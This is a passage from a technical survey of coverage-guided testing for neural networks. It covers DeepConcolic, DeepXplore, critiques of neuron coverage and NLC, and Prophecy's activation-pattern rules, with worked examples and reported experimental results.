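1. neuron i is on for one input and off for the other;
2. every other neuron in i's layer has the same state for both inputs; and
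3. neuron j is on for one input and off for the other.

Three related criteria replace one or both of the flips with a large change in value. The tester decides what counts as large.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* says that a covered pair provides evidence that neuron i independently affects neuron j, but the paper's worked example shows that this is too strong. The three neurons of the first hidden layer have u values of 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input, and −1, 2 and −1 for the other. Only the first neuron changes state, since zero counts as on. A neuron in the next layer, with weights 2, −7 and 1, falls from 0.8 to −14 and turns off, so the pair is covered. But turning off the first neuron alone would lower that sum only to zero, which still counts as on. The rest of the fall comes from the second neuron, whose output rose from 0 to 2. In MC/DC, a condition that is held fixed cannot influence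 the result, but a ReLU that stays on can still change its output by any amount.

### The testing loop

DeepConcolic repeats five steps:

1. It runs the tests and removes the requirements that they satisfy.
2. It ranks the remaining requirements by how close an existing test comes to meeting them. For neuron coverage, it chooses the test and the inactive neuron with the highest u value, after rescaling each layer to make the values comparable. For sign-sign coverage, it takes a neuron j and chooses the neuron in the previous layer whose u value is closest to zero.
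3. It fixes the states of all neurons in the layers before the target and reverses the target's state. For sign-sign coverage, it also fixes the target's layer-mates and reverses neuron j.
4. It solves the linear program for the input that meets these constraints with the smallest change to the chosen test. The measure is the largest change to any single pixel, known as the L∞ distance.
5. It adds the new input to the suite if the input is close enough to one with a known label. Otherwise it tries again until it reaches a cost limit, and then records the requirement as failed.

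The third step negates one constraint and drops those that come after it, as is standard in concolic testing. The linear program leaves out neurons in later layers because they cannot affect the target.

Finally, an oracle (a rule for deciding whether a test passes) compares the network's label for each new input with its label for the nearest known input. If the labels differ, the new input is an adversarial example. This rule assumes that a sufficiently small change never alters the correct answer.

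### The loop on the example network

The example network has two sign-sign requirements, one for h1 and h3 and another for h2 and h3. At A = (1, 0.8), z1 is 0.8 and z2 is 0.2. Since z2 is closer to zero, DeepConcolic would try to flip h2.

The first case turns h2 off and keeps h1 on, which requires x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1. If neither coordinate may change by more than d, x1 is at least 1 − d and x2 is at most 0.8 + d. So x1 ≤ x2 is possible only if d is at least 0.1, and the nearest solution is (0.9, 0.9). The new input follows the path with only h1 on, and the output rises from 1.6 to 1.8. The previous section labels outputs above 1.5 "high" and all others "low", so both inputs are "high" and the new test passes.

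Flipping h1 while keeping h2 on requires a larger change to the input. The nearest input that does this is (0.6, 0.4), where the output is 0.8 and the label is "low". The largest change to a coordinate is 0.4, which exceeds the limit of 0.3 that Sun and colleagues used in their experiments, so this input would not count as an adversarial example.

Under the full sign-sign requirement, h3 must also change sign. Since h3 never turns off, the linear program has no solution for any combination of h1 and h2. Sign-sign coverage of this network therefore cannot rise above 0 of 2, even with the suite A, B, C, D, which covers every path.

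This example conflicts with part of the ranking of criteria in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. The paper calls one criterion weaker than another if a full score on the stronger guarantees a full score on the weaker. It proves that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, since any covered pair includes an input that turns the neuron on. It also ranks sign-sign coverage as weaker than a criterion that requires a test of every activation pattern. In the example, however, a suite with a full score on patterns scores zero on sign-sign coverage, so the second ordering fails when some requirements are impossible to meet.

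A low score may therefore reflect poor tests or impossible requirements. One infeasible linear program isn't enough to tell which, because it rules out only the pattern that the tool fixed in the earlier layers. Four programs, one for each on/off combination of h1 and h2, are enough to show that h3 cannot turn off, but a target behind a layer of 100 neurons could need up to 2¹⁰⁰ programs.

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes two runs on a network that recognises activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. In the first, the linear-programming search started from one test, made 100 attempts to activate the remaining neurons and found no solution. In the second, a different search started from another random input and reached full neuron coverage with three new tests. The neurons could be activated, but not under the constraints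 around the first starting input.

In the same runs, an implementation detail inflated the neuron coverage score. A single random input already reached 99.4%. Berthier and colleagues found that the tool read most layers after the ReLU, where no value is negative, so it counted every neuron there as active.

### Comparison with DeepXplore

Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, the tool for which Pei and colleagues devised neuron coverage. DeepXplore uses gradients instead of a solver. It takes several networks trained for the same task and repeatedly adjusts an input both to raise the output of an inactive neuron and to make one network disagree with the others. A disagreement probably indicates an error, so DeepXplore does not need a labelled input nearby.

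The comparison used one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both tools started from a randomly chosen image. DeepConcolic ran with two distance measures: L∞, and L0, which counts how many pixels change. DeepXplore ran with three kinds of permitted change: lighting, one covering rectangle ("occlusion"), and many small black patches ("blackout"). The table gives the neuron coverage that each reached:

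| Tool and setting | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L∞ | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic scored higher in every comparison, although by less than two points in one. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while the experiments allowed up to 12 hours, and the paper does not compare the tools over equal running times. DeepXplore also had to satisfy its image constraints and look for disagreements. In their own tests, Pei and colleagues reached 100% neuron coverage on three MNIST networks in about seven seconds, using nine starting images and leaving out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. The table supports the claim that DeepConcolic can reach neurons that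 DeepXplore missed in this setting, but it does not show that DeepConcolic is more efficient.

The L0 row is also weaker evidence for symbolic methods than it appears. The number of changed pixels is not a linear function of the input, so the linear program cannot minimise it, and DeepConcolic uses a general optimisation search instead. Sun and colleagues class this search as symbolic analysis because it handles a set of test cases in a single run. However, the search doesn't solve a path condition, and it produced the highest score in the table.

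### Adversarial examples

Sun and colleagues then ran DeepConcolic with three criteria. For sign-sign and boundary coverage they began with 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons, to save time. The table shows the percentage of generated tests that were adversarial, within a limit of 0.3 for L∞ or 100 pixels for L0:

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
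| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

The L0 search was too slow for sign-sign coverage. In some of the adversarial examples, the change was as small as possible, with either only one pixel changed or no pixel changed by more than one of its 255 brightness steps.

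The rates follow no consistent order. On MNIST, neuron coverage produced the most adversarial examples with L∞, but its rate with L0 was only about one twenty-sixth as high. On CIFAR-10, its rate was higher with L0 than with L∞. Sign-sign coverage, the more demanding criterion, had the lowest rate in both columns where it was used. Sun and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine coverage criteria with several distance measures. The results give no reason to expect a stricter criterion to produce more adversarial examples, and whether such coverage predicts faults at all is a separate question.

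Besides requirements about on and off states, the framework can express a Lipschitz requirement, which is met by two nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs. A pair that meets it for a high c shows where a small change in input has a large effect on the output. For one MNIST image, the highest ratio of output difference to input distance among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. It used a different optimisation method here, which moves the two inputs in turn and keeps any improvement.

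### Sign-sign coverage on ten small networks

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* evaluates the linear-programming method more fully, using ten MNIST networks. Each network had three to five hidden layers of at most 99 neurons and was at least 97% accurate. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial. The adversarial rates are not directly comparable with the 0.02% above, because the paper plots adversarial examples by distance instead of applying a single distance limit.

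Coverage tended to be lower in deeper layers, while most adversarial examples came from tests of the middle layers. The networks with the lowest coverage scores all had five hidden layers. Some of the missing pairs may be impossible, like those of h3, but the scores do not distinguish them from pairs the search failed to reach.

Each linear program had between about 3,300 and 3,900 constraints and took 0.49 to 0.94 seconds to solve on a laptop. The number of programs adds more to the total time. The biggest of the ten networks has only 378 hidden neurons but nearly 23,000 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers, so one attempt at each pair would take about four and a half hours at the reported speeds. The paper therefore also tested a shorter list, which pairs each neuron j with only the ten previous-layer neurons that have the largest weights for it. This reduces the biggest network's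 list to about 3,000 pairs. Coverage and adversarial rates stayed similar with the shorter lists.

### Larger networks and gradient search

The individual programs also grow with the network. Berthier and colleagues ran DeepConcolic on a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The network has three ReLU layers, with 21,632 neurons in the first. Their logs show how far each search got:

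| Criterion and search | Iterations | Coverage before | Coverage after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, L0 optimisation | 100 | 36.49% | 56.94% | under 1 minute |
| Neuron coverage, linear programming, first ReLU layer only | 10 | 37.49% | 37.84% | under 15 minutes |
| Sign-sign coverage, linear programming | 10 | 0% | 0.0034% | under 15 minutes |
| Relaxed sign-sign coverage, gradient search | 10 | 0% | 1.37% | about 12 minutes |

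In the second run, ten new tests activated 75 of the roughly 13,500 neurons that were still inactive. In the third, a typical program had more than 100,000 constraints, and the time depended on CPLEX, a commercial solver. The tool does not check all the pairs among the initial 100 images, so those images may have covered some even though the scores start at zero. Only the first run found adversarial examples, four among 92 tests.

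For large networks, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* replaces the solver with a gradient search. The search takes an image p and creates a second input q with the fast gradient sign method. It moves q closer to p if neurons that should keep their state have changed, and further away if the required flips have not yet happened. It adjusts the step size by repeated halving and stops after a set number of attempts. With this search, sign-sign coverage on a CIFAR-10 network exceeded 90%.

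The largest experiment used VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. To limit the number of pairs to cover, the paper replaced single neurons with groups and sampled 2,000 pairs of groups. With groups of at most 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of a layer, 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6% of the resulting tests, respectively, were adversarial. About half of the pixels changed, each very slightly. The earlier-layer group in each pair was arbitrary, so covering a pair reveals little about any particular feature the network has learned.

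Gradient search needs no linear program, but it loses the ability to show that a requirement is impossible for a fixed pattern. When it fails, a suitable input may still exist in a direction it did not try.

DeepConcolic remains useful for examining a chosen part of a network because each requirement names particular neurons. Its demonstration paper, *DeepConcolic* (2019), presents this as a new feature, and *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) describes it as helping people analyze a network's internal structure. The 2021 version handles only feed-forward classifiers, and a different tool introduced concolic testing of attention layers.

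*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* is more critical of the approach, arguing that concolic testing scales poorly and that networks lack explicit control flow, which makes their symbolic encoding "inherently ambiguous". The Fashion-MNIST runs support the point about scale. But the encoding is not ambiguous for ReLU networks, because the constraints for an activation pattern describe one path exactly.

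## Whether neuron coverage indicates good testing

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017, using the same reasoning as code coverage. If no test activates a neuron, the tests may have missed a failure that involves it. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) also compares neurons to program statements.

Researchers have used this argument to support three separate claims:

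- Raising coverage helps a tool find adversarial examples.
- A test suite with higher coverage is better than one with lower coverage.
- High coverage is evidence that a network is safe to use.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For instance, a tool could find thousands of adversarial examples even if its coverage score did not indicate which of two test suites is better.

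### Where the comparison with code breaks down

A programmer writes each line of code for a purpose, so a tester can ask whether the line does what it was meant to do. A neuron has no written specification, so if it turns on for a photograph of a dog, nobody can say whether it should have, only whether the network's final answer is right.

A fault in a network also rarely comes from one neuron, because training adjusts all the weights together. In the example network, raising x1 lowers the output only when h2 is on and h1 is off, so neither neuron causes the fault alone.

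Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, note that a single neuron can respond to things as different as cats, foxes and cars. Even if every neuron detected only one feature, full coverage could be weak evidence of thorough testing. Suppose a driving network has one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. One picture with a vehicle and a stop sign would cover both neurons, even if the tester never tried a road with only a vehicle, only a stop sign, or neither.

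Coverage also depends on what the images show. *NCCR* (2025) examined three MNIST networks and found that images of the same digit activate similar neurons, while images of different digits activate different ones. It concludes that "blindly attempting to increase Neuron Coverage is unreasonable". This is a good reason not to push up the coverage of a single image, but a weaker objection to seeking a test suite whose images together activate many neurons.

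A more basic difficulty is that neural networks may treat inputs differently even when those inputs count as the same for coverage. Testers of ordinary software often let one test stand for many because they assume that inputs which exercise the same code behave alike. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues that this assumption fails for neural networks because adversarial examples lie throughout the pieces into which coverage criteria divide the input space. DeepCheck's same-path attacks showed that even path coverage has this weakness.

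### Raising coverage to find adversarial examples

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues questioned the early successes of coverage-based tools. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were everywhere in the finely divided space that the criteria create, while natural samples were very sparse. They concluded that the tools probably found failures by searching for adversarial inputs, not by raising coverage. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in DeepXplore, because its search for disagreement between networks could produce failures even without the goal of activating new neurons.

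Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by adding a term that encourages it to two standard attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change to an image that alters the network's answer. Projected gradient descent increases the network's error step by step while keeping the change within a fixed limit. The added term penalises uneven activation within a layer, which tends to turn on neurons that would otherwise stay off. At a threshold of 0.2, it raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% relative to the original images.

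The study used eight networks, which classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs or predicted steering angles. It generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, with different settings for the attack and the added term. For each network, attack and coverage threshold, the researchers calculated how coverage correlated with the attack's success rate. They also examined how realistic the images looked and how evenly the network's answers were distributed among the classes. They counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7:

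| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even distribution of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with attack success came from one network, a ten-layer MNIST classifier, under the Carlini-Wagner attack. A similar network with five layers had weak negative correlations at the same thresholds. Because the relationship changes sign between such similar networks, it is of little use to a tester.

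The experiment is less convincing as evidence that coverage does harm. The average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% when the term had its largest weight. But a larger weight also gives less priority to fooling the network, so some of the decline comes from competition between the two goals. The results show that adding coverage as a goal did not help these attacks, but not that high-coverage suites are worse than low-coverage ones when the suites are built in some other way.

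The uneven answers are easier to explain, because images of some classes tend to activate more neurons than others. In one test, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 MNIST images, 30 of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's answers were "8", the digit whose images tend to activate the most neurons even before they are altered. A test generator can therefore raise coverage by pushing many images towards one class. The researchers also found that DeepXplore and a related tool had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

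*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) recommends searching directly for inputs that a classifier misclassifies instead of trying to make the tests diverse, because the purpose of testing is to find those inputs. The evidence favours this advice for finding adversarial examples. Coverage-guided tools do find them, but Li and colleagues give a good reason to attribute their success to other parts of the search rather than to coverage.

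### Comparing test suites of equal size

Early studies often found that adding adversarial images to a set of ordinary ones raised coverage, and took this as a sign that coverage reflects test quality. However, adding the images also doubled the size of the set, which could itself have raised coverage.

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, which reached 58.53% k-multisection coverage, the measure that divides each neuron's range into sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%. They then compared suites of equal size on nine combinations of network and dataset. In most cases, the five neuron-based coverage criteria had at best a weak positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs.

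A revised version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020), reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers used ten combinations of network and dataset, including speech and text. For each combination, they built 500 test suites of 800 inputs, with the network misclassifying between 0 and 70% of the inputs in a suite. Most of the misclassified inputs had to be adversarial, because accurate networks make few mistakes on natural inputs. They measured whether suites with more errors also had higher coverage, first with every class present and then with only a tenth of the classes.

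The table gives the correlations for one MNIST network, where a tenth of the classes means a single digit. Each range covers four methods of generating adversarial inputs:

| Criterion | All ten digits | One digit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.05 to 0.22 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| k-multisection coverage | −0.97 to −0.85 | 0.53 to 0.96 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | −0.30 to 0.51 | −0.47 to 0.46 |
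| Surprise coverage (likelihood version) | 0.97 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Surprise coverage instead measures how unusual the network's activations on each test are compared with those on the training data, divides the range of this measure into sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach.

Yan and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two columns to the classes in each suite. If a suite contains only zeros and the network mistakes one of them for a six, that image probably activates neurons that sixes normally activate. This raises coverage, because no other image in the suite has activated them. In a suite with all ten digits, real sixes have already activated those neurons.

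The same explanation accounts for another positive result. Across six image classifiers, neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in the test suite, with correlations between 0.65 and 1.00. These correlations use the median coverage at each of ten levels of diversity, so they don't show differences between individual suites. A tester with labelled images can count the classes directly, so the finding would be more useful for unlabelled images.

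Yan and colleagues recommend generating tests from one class at a time. In a trial on MNIST, a generator guided by neuron coverage produced more misclassified inputs when its starting images came from fewer classes. The trial did not compare searches with and without coverage guidance, so it does not address Li and colleagues' objection.

They also tried sign-sign coverage, the main criterion that DeepConcolic adapted from aviation, on a CIFAR-10 network. Across 200 suites of 1,000 inputs, its correlation with the share of errors was −0.54. The experiment used only one network and one attack, but it provided no evidence that considering pairs of neurons solves the problem.

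Surprise coverage performed much better, but it depends heavily on the upper limit the tester chooses for surprise. Inputs above that limit count as irrelevant, such as a picture of an apple given to a traffic-sign classifier. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the correlation between surprise coverage and the share of adversarial inputs was about 0.91 with no inputs excluded. When they lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation fell to between −0.23 and 0.08.

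The experimental set-up can change the other results just as much. In the first version of the study, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of 0.27 with the share of adversarial inputs. In the revised version, which used the same network design, dataset and attack, it had a correlation of −0.94 with the share of errors. The two versions also built their test suites differently. A single correlation is therefore weak evidence for or against a criterion.

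### What should count as a fault

Most of these experiments use adversarial inputs, but many testers care more about mistakes on natural inputs. Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test suite's structural coverage and the number of natural inputs the network misclassified. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) argues that its results refute this finding. It measures which combinations of input values a dataset contains, and treats this as equivalent to coverage of the network's input layer. But the input layer contains no learned behaviour, so coverage of hidden neurons may not be useful even if this measure of the data is.

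Counting misclassified inputs can also give a misleading measure of a test suite. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that many of these inputs may have the same underlying cause. By that count, a suite with 100 versions of one failure would look better than a suite with ten different failures. The paper therefore groups misclassified inputs into clusters and treats each cluster as an approximation of one fault.

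*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a 2026 review by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, argues that coverage should not track the share of tests that fail. In ordinary software, a single test that reveals a fault usually covers less code than a large suite in which every test passes. A suite made only of extreme cases could find many failures but leave most normal behaviour untested.

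This objection weakens the negative results as well as the positive ones, because both rely on the share of failing tests. Defenders of neuron coverage would still need to show that it tracks something valuable. Kim and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers plant faults in networks and check whether suites with higher coverage detect more of them. The relationship may be modest even in ordinary software. Yan and colleagues cite a study of Java programs that found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness after controlling for suite size.

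### Finer criteria and Neural Coverage

A common reply to the critics is that basic neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that full coverage still left unusual behaviour undiscovered. But in Pei and colleagues' experiments, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

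*NPC* (2022) addresses a different complaint, that existing criteria are hard to interpret. It proposes neuron path coverage, which is meant to describe the network's decision structure in a way that resembles a program's control flow. But dividing the input space more finely does not necessarily help. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises Li and colleagues' argument that structural criteria may divide the space too coarsely to isolate adversarial examples, but too finely to help with natural mistakes, which are rare.

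Yuan and colleagues proposed a more radical change in 2023 with Neural Coverage, or NLC. They set out eight requirements for a good criterion. Among other things, it should use each neuron's exact output instead of a threshold, take account of how neurons vary together, and have no settings for the tester to choose. NLC measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread over the test suite. For a layer of m neurons, it is

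NLC = (1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all neurons i and j,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of the two neurons' outputs, or the variance if i and j are the same neuron. The network's score is the total over all layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed earlier criteria.

Kim and colleagues object that NLC lacks two properties that any coverage criterion should have. Adding a test should never lower the score (monotonicity), and the order in which the tests run should not affect it. They illustrate both with a single neuron. For monotonicity, two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

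The same thing happens in the example network. The suite of A and B has an NLC of 0.3125, calculated over the network's three ReLUs. Adding C = (0.5, 1) lowers the NLC to about 0.208, even though C takes a new path and raises path coverage from two of the four paths to three.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with falling scores by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The result therefore depends on the order of the tests. In the single-neuron illustration, starting with 10 and −10 gives a final score of 100, because 5 and −5 are then ignored. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

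To measure how much order matters, Kim and colleagues calculated NLC 20 times for each of six combinations of network and dataset, shuffling the test images each time. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. Differences of this size could change the ranking of two similar suites.

They found another problem in how NLC adds up the layers. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the rest of the network had little effect on the score. They suggest reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the outputs occupy. They acknowledge that using the determinant would not fix the more basic problems. It also works poorly for ReLU networks, because a layer's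 determinant is zero if even one of its neurons stays off throughout the tests.

Kim and colleagues also dispute part of the evidence that NLC outperforms other criteria. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that certain test suites were better than others and checked which criteria ranked them in that order. For instance, they assumed that the ordinary test set should score higher than a set of slightly altered images that left the network's answers unchanged. Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of suite on 101 CIFAR-10 networks with deliberately introduced faults. The altered images detected 46 of the faulty networks, and the ordinary test set detected 44. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they must be worse.

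Kim and Yoo, who co-wrote the review, had helped to create surprise coverage, a rival to NLC. However, the review's main objections rest on arithmetic that anyone can check. The objections do not rule out using NLC to guide a test generator, and Kim, Yoo and their co-authors accept that Yuan and colleagues tested this use properly.

### Coverage as evidence of safety

A developer who wants to know when to stop testing needs a score with a known maximum, but NLC can grow without limit. Neuron, branch and path coverage have a maximum, but reaching it would not show that a network is safe.

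*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains why a better criterion would not remove this difficulty. High neuron coverage suggests that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. If the training data left out something important, the network may have no neurons that respond to it, and a test set with the same omission could still reach 100% coverage. For example, a classifier trained and tested only on daylight photographs could have full coverage and fail at night.

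Retraining experiments give no better support for treating coverage as a measure of safety. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* describes a study by Dong and colleagues in which networks with higher coverage after retraining were not necessarily more robust. The coverage criteria did correlate with one another, but this isn't evidence that they are valid, because they all measure related features of the same activations.

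The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reviewed 89 papers. It says the field assumes that exploring more of a model's behaviour is more likely to reveal errors, yet it lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. It also calls for standard evaluation methods. The survey criticises concolic testing because symbolic encodings of networks scale poorly, but that is a separate problem. A faster solver would let a tool such as DeepConcolic satisfy more coverage requirements, but it would not show that satisfying them makes a network safer.

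## Prophecy: input rules drawn from activation patterns

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) looks for activation patterns that guarantee a property of the network's output. Its rules have the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the answer is 6". They show what the network does when a given pattern occurs, which coverage scores do not. This work led to a tool called Prophecy.

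DeepCheck's path conditions can already support rules of this kind, but they fix the state of every ReLU, so a rule may cover little more than one image. Many of those states may not affect the network's answer. Prophecy tries to leave them out so that each rule covers more inputs.

### Input properties and layer properties

Each rule has a precondition, which fixes the states of some neurons, and a postcondition, which describes the output. Gopinath and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule by which neurons the precondition fixes.

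An *input property* that fixes a neuron must also fix every earlier neuron that feeds into it. The precondition is then a list of linear inequalities, as it is for a full path, and the inputs that satisfy it form a convex set.

A *layer property* fixes the on/off states of neurons in one inner layer and leaves the earlier layers free. Inputs with different activations in the earlier layers can produce the same states in that layer, so the rule covers a union of convex sets. Suppose the third ReLU of the example network had a bias of −0.4 instead of 1. It would be on for C = (0.5, 1), because of h1, and for D = (0.5, 0), because of h2, but off at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). A rule that required only this neuron to be on would therefore cover a set that is not convex.

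Layer properties can group images that differ in their pixels but that the network represents as having the same features. The choice of layer matters, because a rule about a layer very close to the output may capture little more than the network's prediction.

### Relaxing a path condition

The first algorithm finds input properties. It starts with one input and the states of all the ReLUs for that input, and it uses a solver for ReLU networks, Reluplex, to check each step:

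1. It checks whether the full pattern guarantees the postcondition. If not, it returns the pattern with the postcondition added as a further constraint on the inputs.
2. It frees all the neurons in the last hidden layer, then those in the layer before, and so on until the guarantee fails. It then restores the layer where this happened.
3. It tries to free the neurons in that layer one at a time, and restores a neuron only if the guarantee fails without it.

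In the example network, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and outputs above 1.5 again count as "high". At D, h1 is off, h2 and h3 are on, and the label is "low". Freeing h3 changes nothing, since it is always on. Freeing the first layer too would leave no conditions, and A = (1, 0.8) is "high", so the algorithm restores h1 and h2. It cannot free h1, because A also has h2 on and would meet the remaining condition despite being "high". It can free h2, because the output is 1 − h2 whenever h1 is off, which never exceeds 1.

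The resulting rule is "if h1 is off, the label is low", or, in terms of the inputs, "if x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the label is low". It covers two of the network's four paths.

The final rule is minimal in the sense that freeing any remaining neuron would make it invalid. A different starting input, or a different order in step 3, may lead to a rule that covers more inputs. Finding the best rule would require checking exponentially many patterns. The number of solver calls in this procedure grows only with the number of layers and their width, but each call can still be slow.

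### Learning rules from recorded patterns

The second algorithm finds layer properties mainly from data. It runs the network on many inputs and records the network's output and which neurons in the chosen layer are on. It then trains a decision tree on these records, which checks one neuron at a time until it reaches a leaf that gives an output. The tree summarises the data and is not an exact copy of the network.

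Each path to a leaf is a candidate rule. The algorithm keeps only the rules that lead to pure leaves, where all the recorded inputs have the same answer, and ranks them by support. A rule's support is the number of recorded inputs that match its pattern or, formally, the probability that an input from the expected distribution matches it.

For the example network, a tree trained on A, B, C and D could give three rules:

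| Rule | Support | True for all inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| h1 off → low | 2 (B and D) | Yes, the output never exceeds 1 |
| h1 on, h2 off → low | 1 (C) | No, (0.9, 0.9) gives 1.8 |
| h1 on, h2 on → high | 1 (A) | No, (1, 0.7) gives 1.4 |

All three rules fit the data perfectly, but only one is true. The tree could equally well have checked h2 first and produced the false rule "h2 off → low", also with a support of 2.

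A solver can determine whether the postcondition holds for every input that matches the rule. If it finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds to the rule the states of any other neurons in the layer that are the same for all the supporting inputs. The rule still matches those inputs but excludes some unseen ones. If the proof fails again, the algorithm requires every neuron in the layer to have the state it has for one supporting input, and if that also fails, it discards the rule. For networks too large for a solver, the alternative is to measure the rule's precision, the share of matching inputs in new data for which the postcondition holds.

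### Rules for collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring a version made of 45 neural networks. Each network takes readings such as an intruding aircraft's distance, direction and speed, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of these networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, using 384,221 labelled inputs.

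Training the trees took about 45 seconds per layer and produced between 734 and 3,923 candidate rules for each combination of layer and advisory. The best-supported rule was for "clear of conflict" at layer 5 and matched about 109,000 inputs, more than a quarter of the data. Reluplex took less than five minutes to prove a strengthened version of this rule that fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

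The researchers then added the states of the earlier layers to turn this rule into input properties. They proved 3,600 of these, taking about a minute each on average. Together these properties cover 5,532 inputs, or roughly 1.5 each, while the original layer rule matches about twenty times as many. Some other input patterns with high support remained unproved after 12 hours.

Layer rules can also shorten other proofs. To prove that every input in some region gets a certain advisory, an engineer can show that every input in the region produces the rule's pattern, and that the pattern guarantees the advisory. The first proof involves only part of the network, and the second is reusable for other regions. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three regions where the advisory should be "clear of conflict":

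| Region | Direct proof | Proof using the layer-5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | Unfinished after 12 hours | About 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | About 5 hours | About 1 hour 36 minutes |

Only the first result tests the idea cleanly. In regions 2 and 3, the rule matched 5,276 of 7,618 and 256 of 441 training inputs. The researchers therefore checked the known paths to the pattern separately, divided the rest of each region into pieces, and ran these checks in parallel. The times for these two regions count only the longest job in the final stage, so they understate the total computation.

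### Rules for handwritten digits

For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues used a network with ten layers of ten ReLUs. They list 22 input properties and eight layer properties. Half of the input properties match fewer than 20 images, and one that fixes all 100 neurons matches a single image. By contrast, a layer property that fixes six neurons in the seventh layer matches 5,145 of the roughly 6,000 images of a 6 in the training set.

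Some proofs failed because the solver found an image that matched the pattern but received a different label. These images were close to correctly classified ones, so they are possible adversarial examples.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, built one pattern for each digit instead of many. Each pattern included the neurons that had the same state in at least a chosen share of that digit's training images. With the share set to 100%, the pattern for 0 matched 967 of the 980 test zeros, but also 20 images of other digits. Lowering the share to 99% added neurons, and the pattern then matched 775 zeros and one image of another digit. At 95%, it matched only 376 zeros and no images of other digits.

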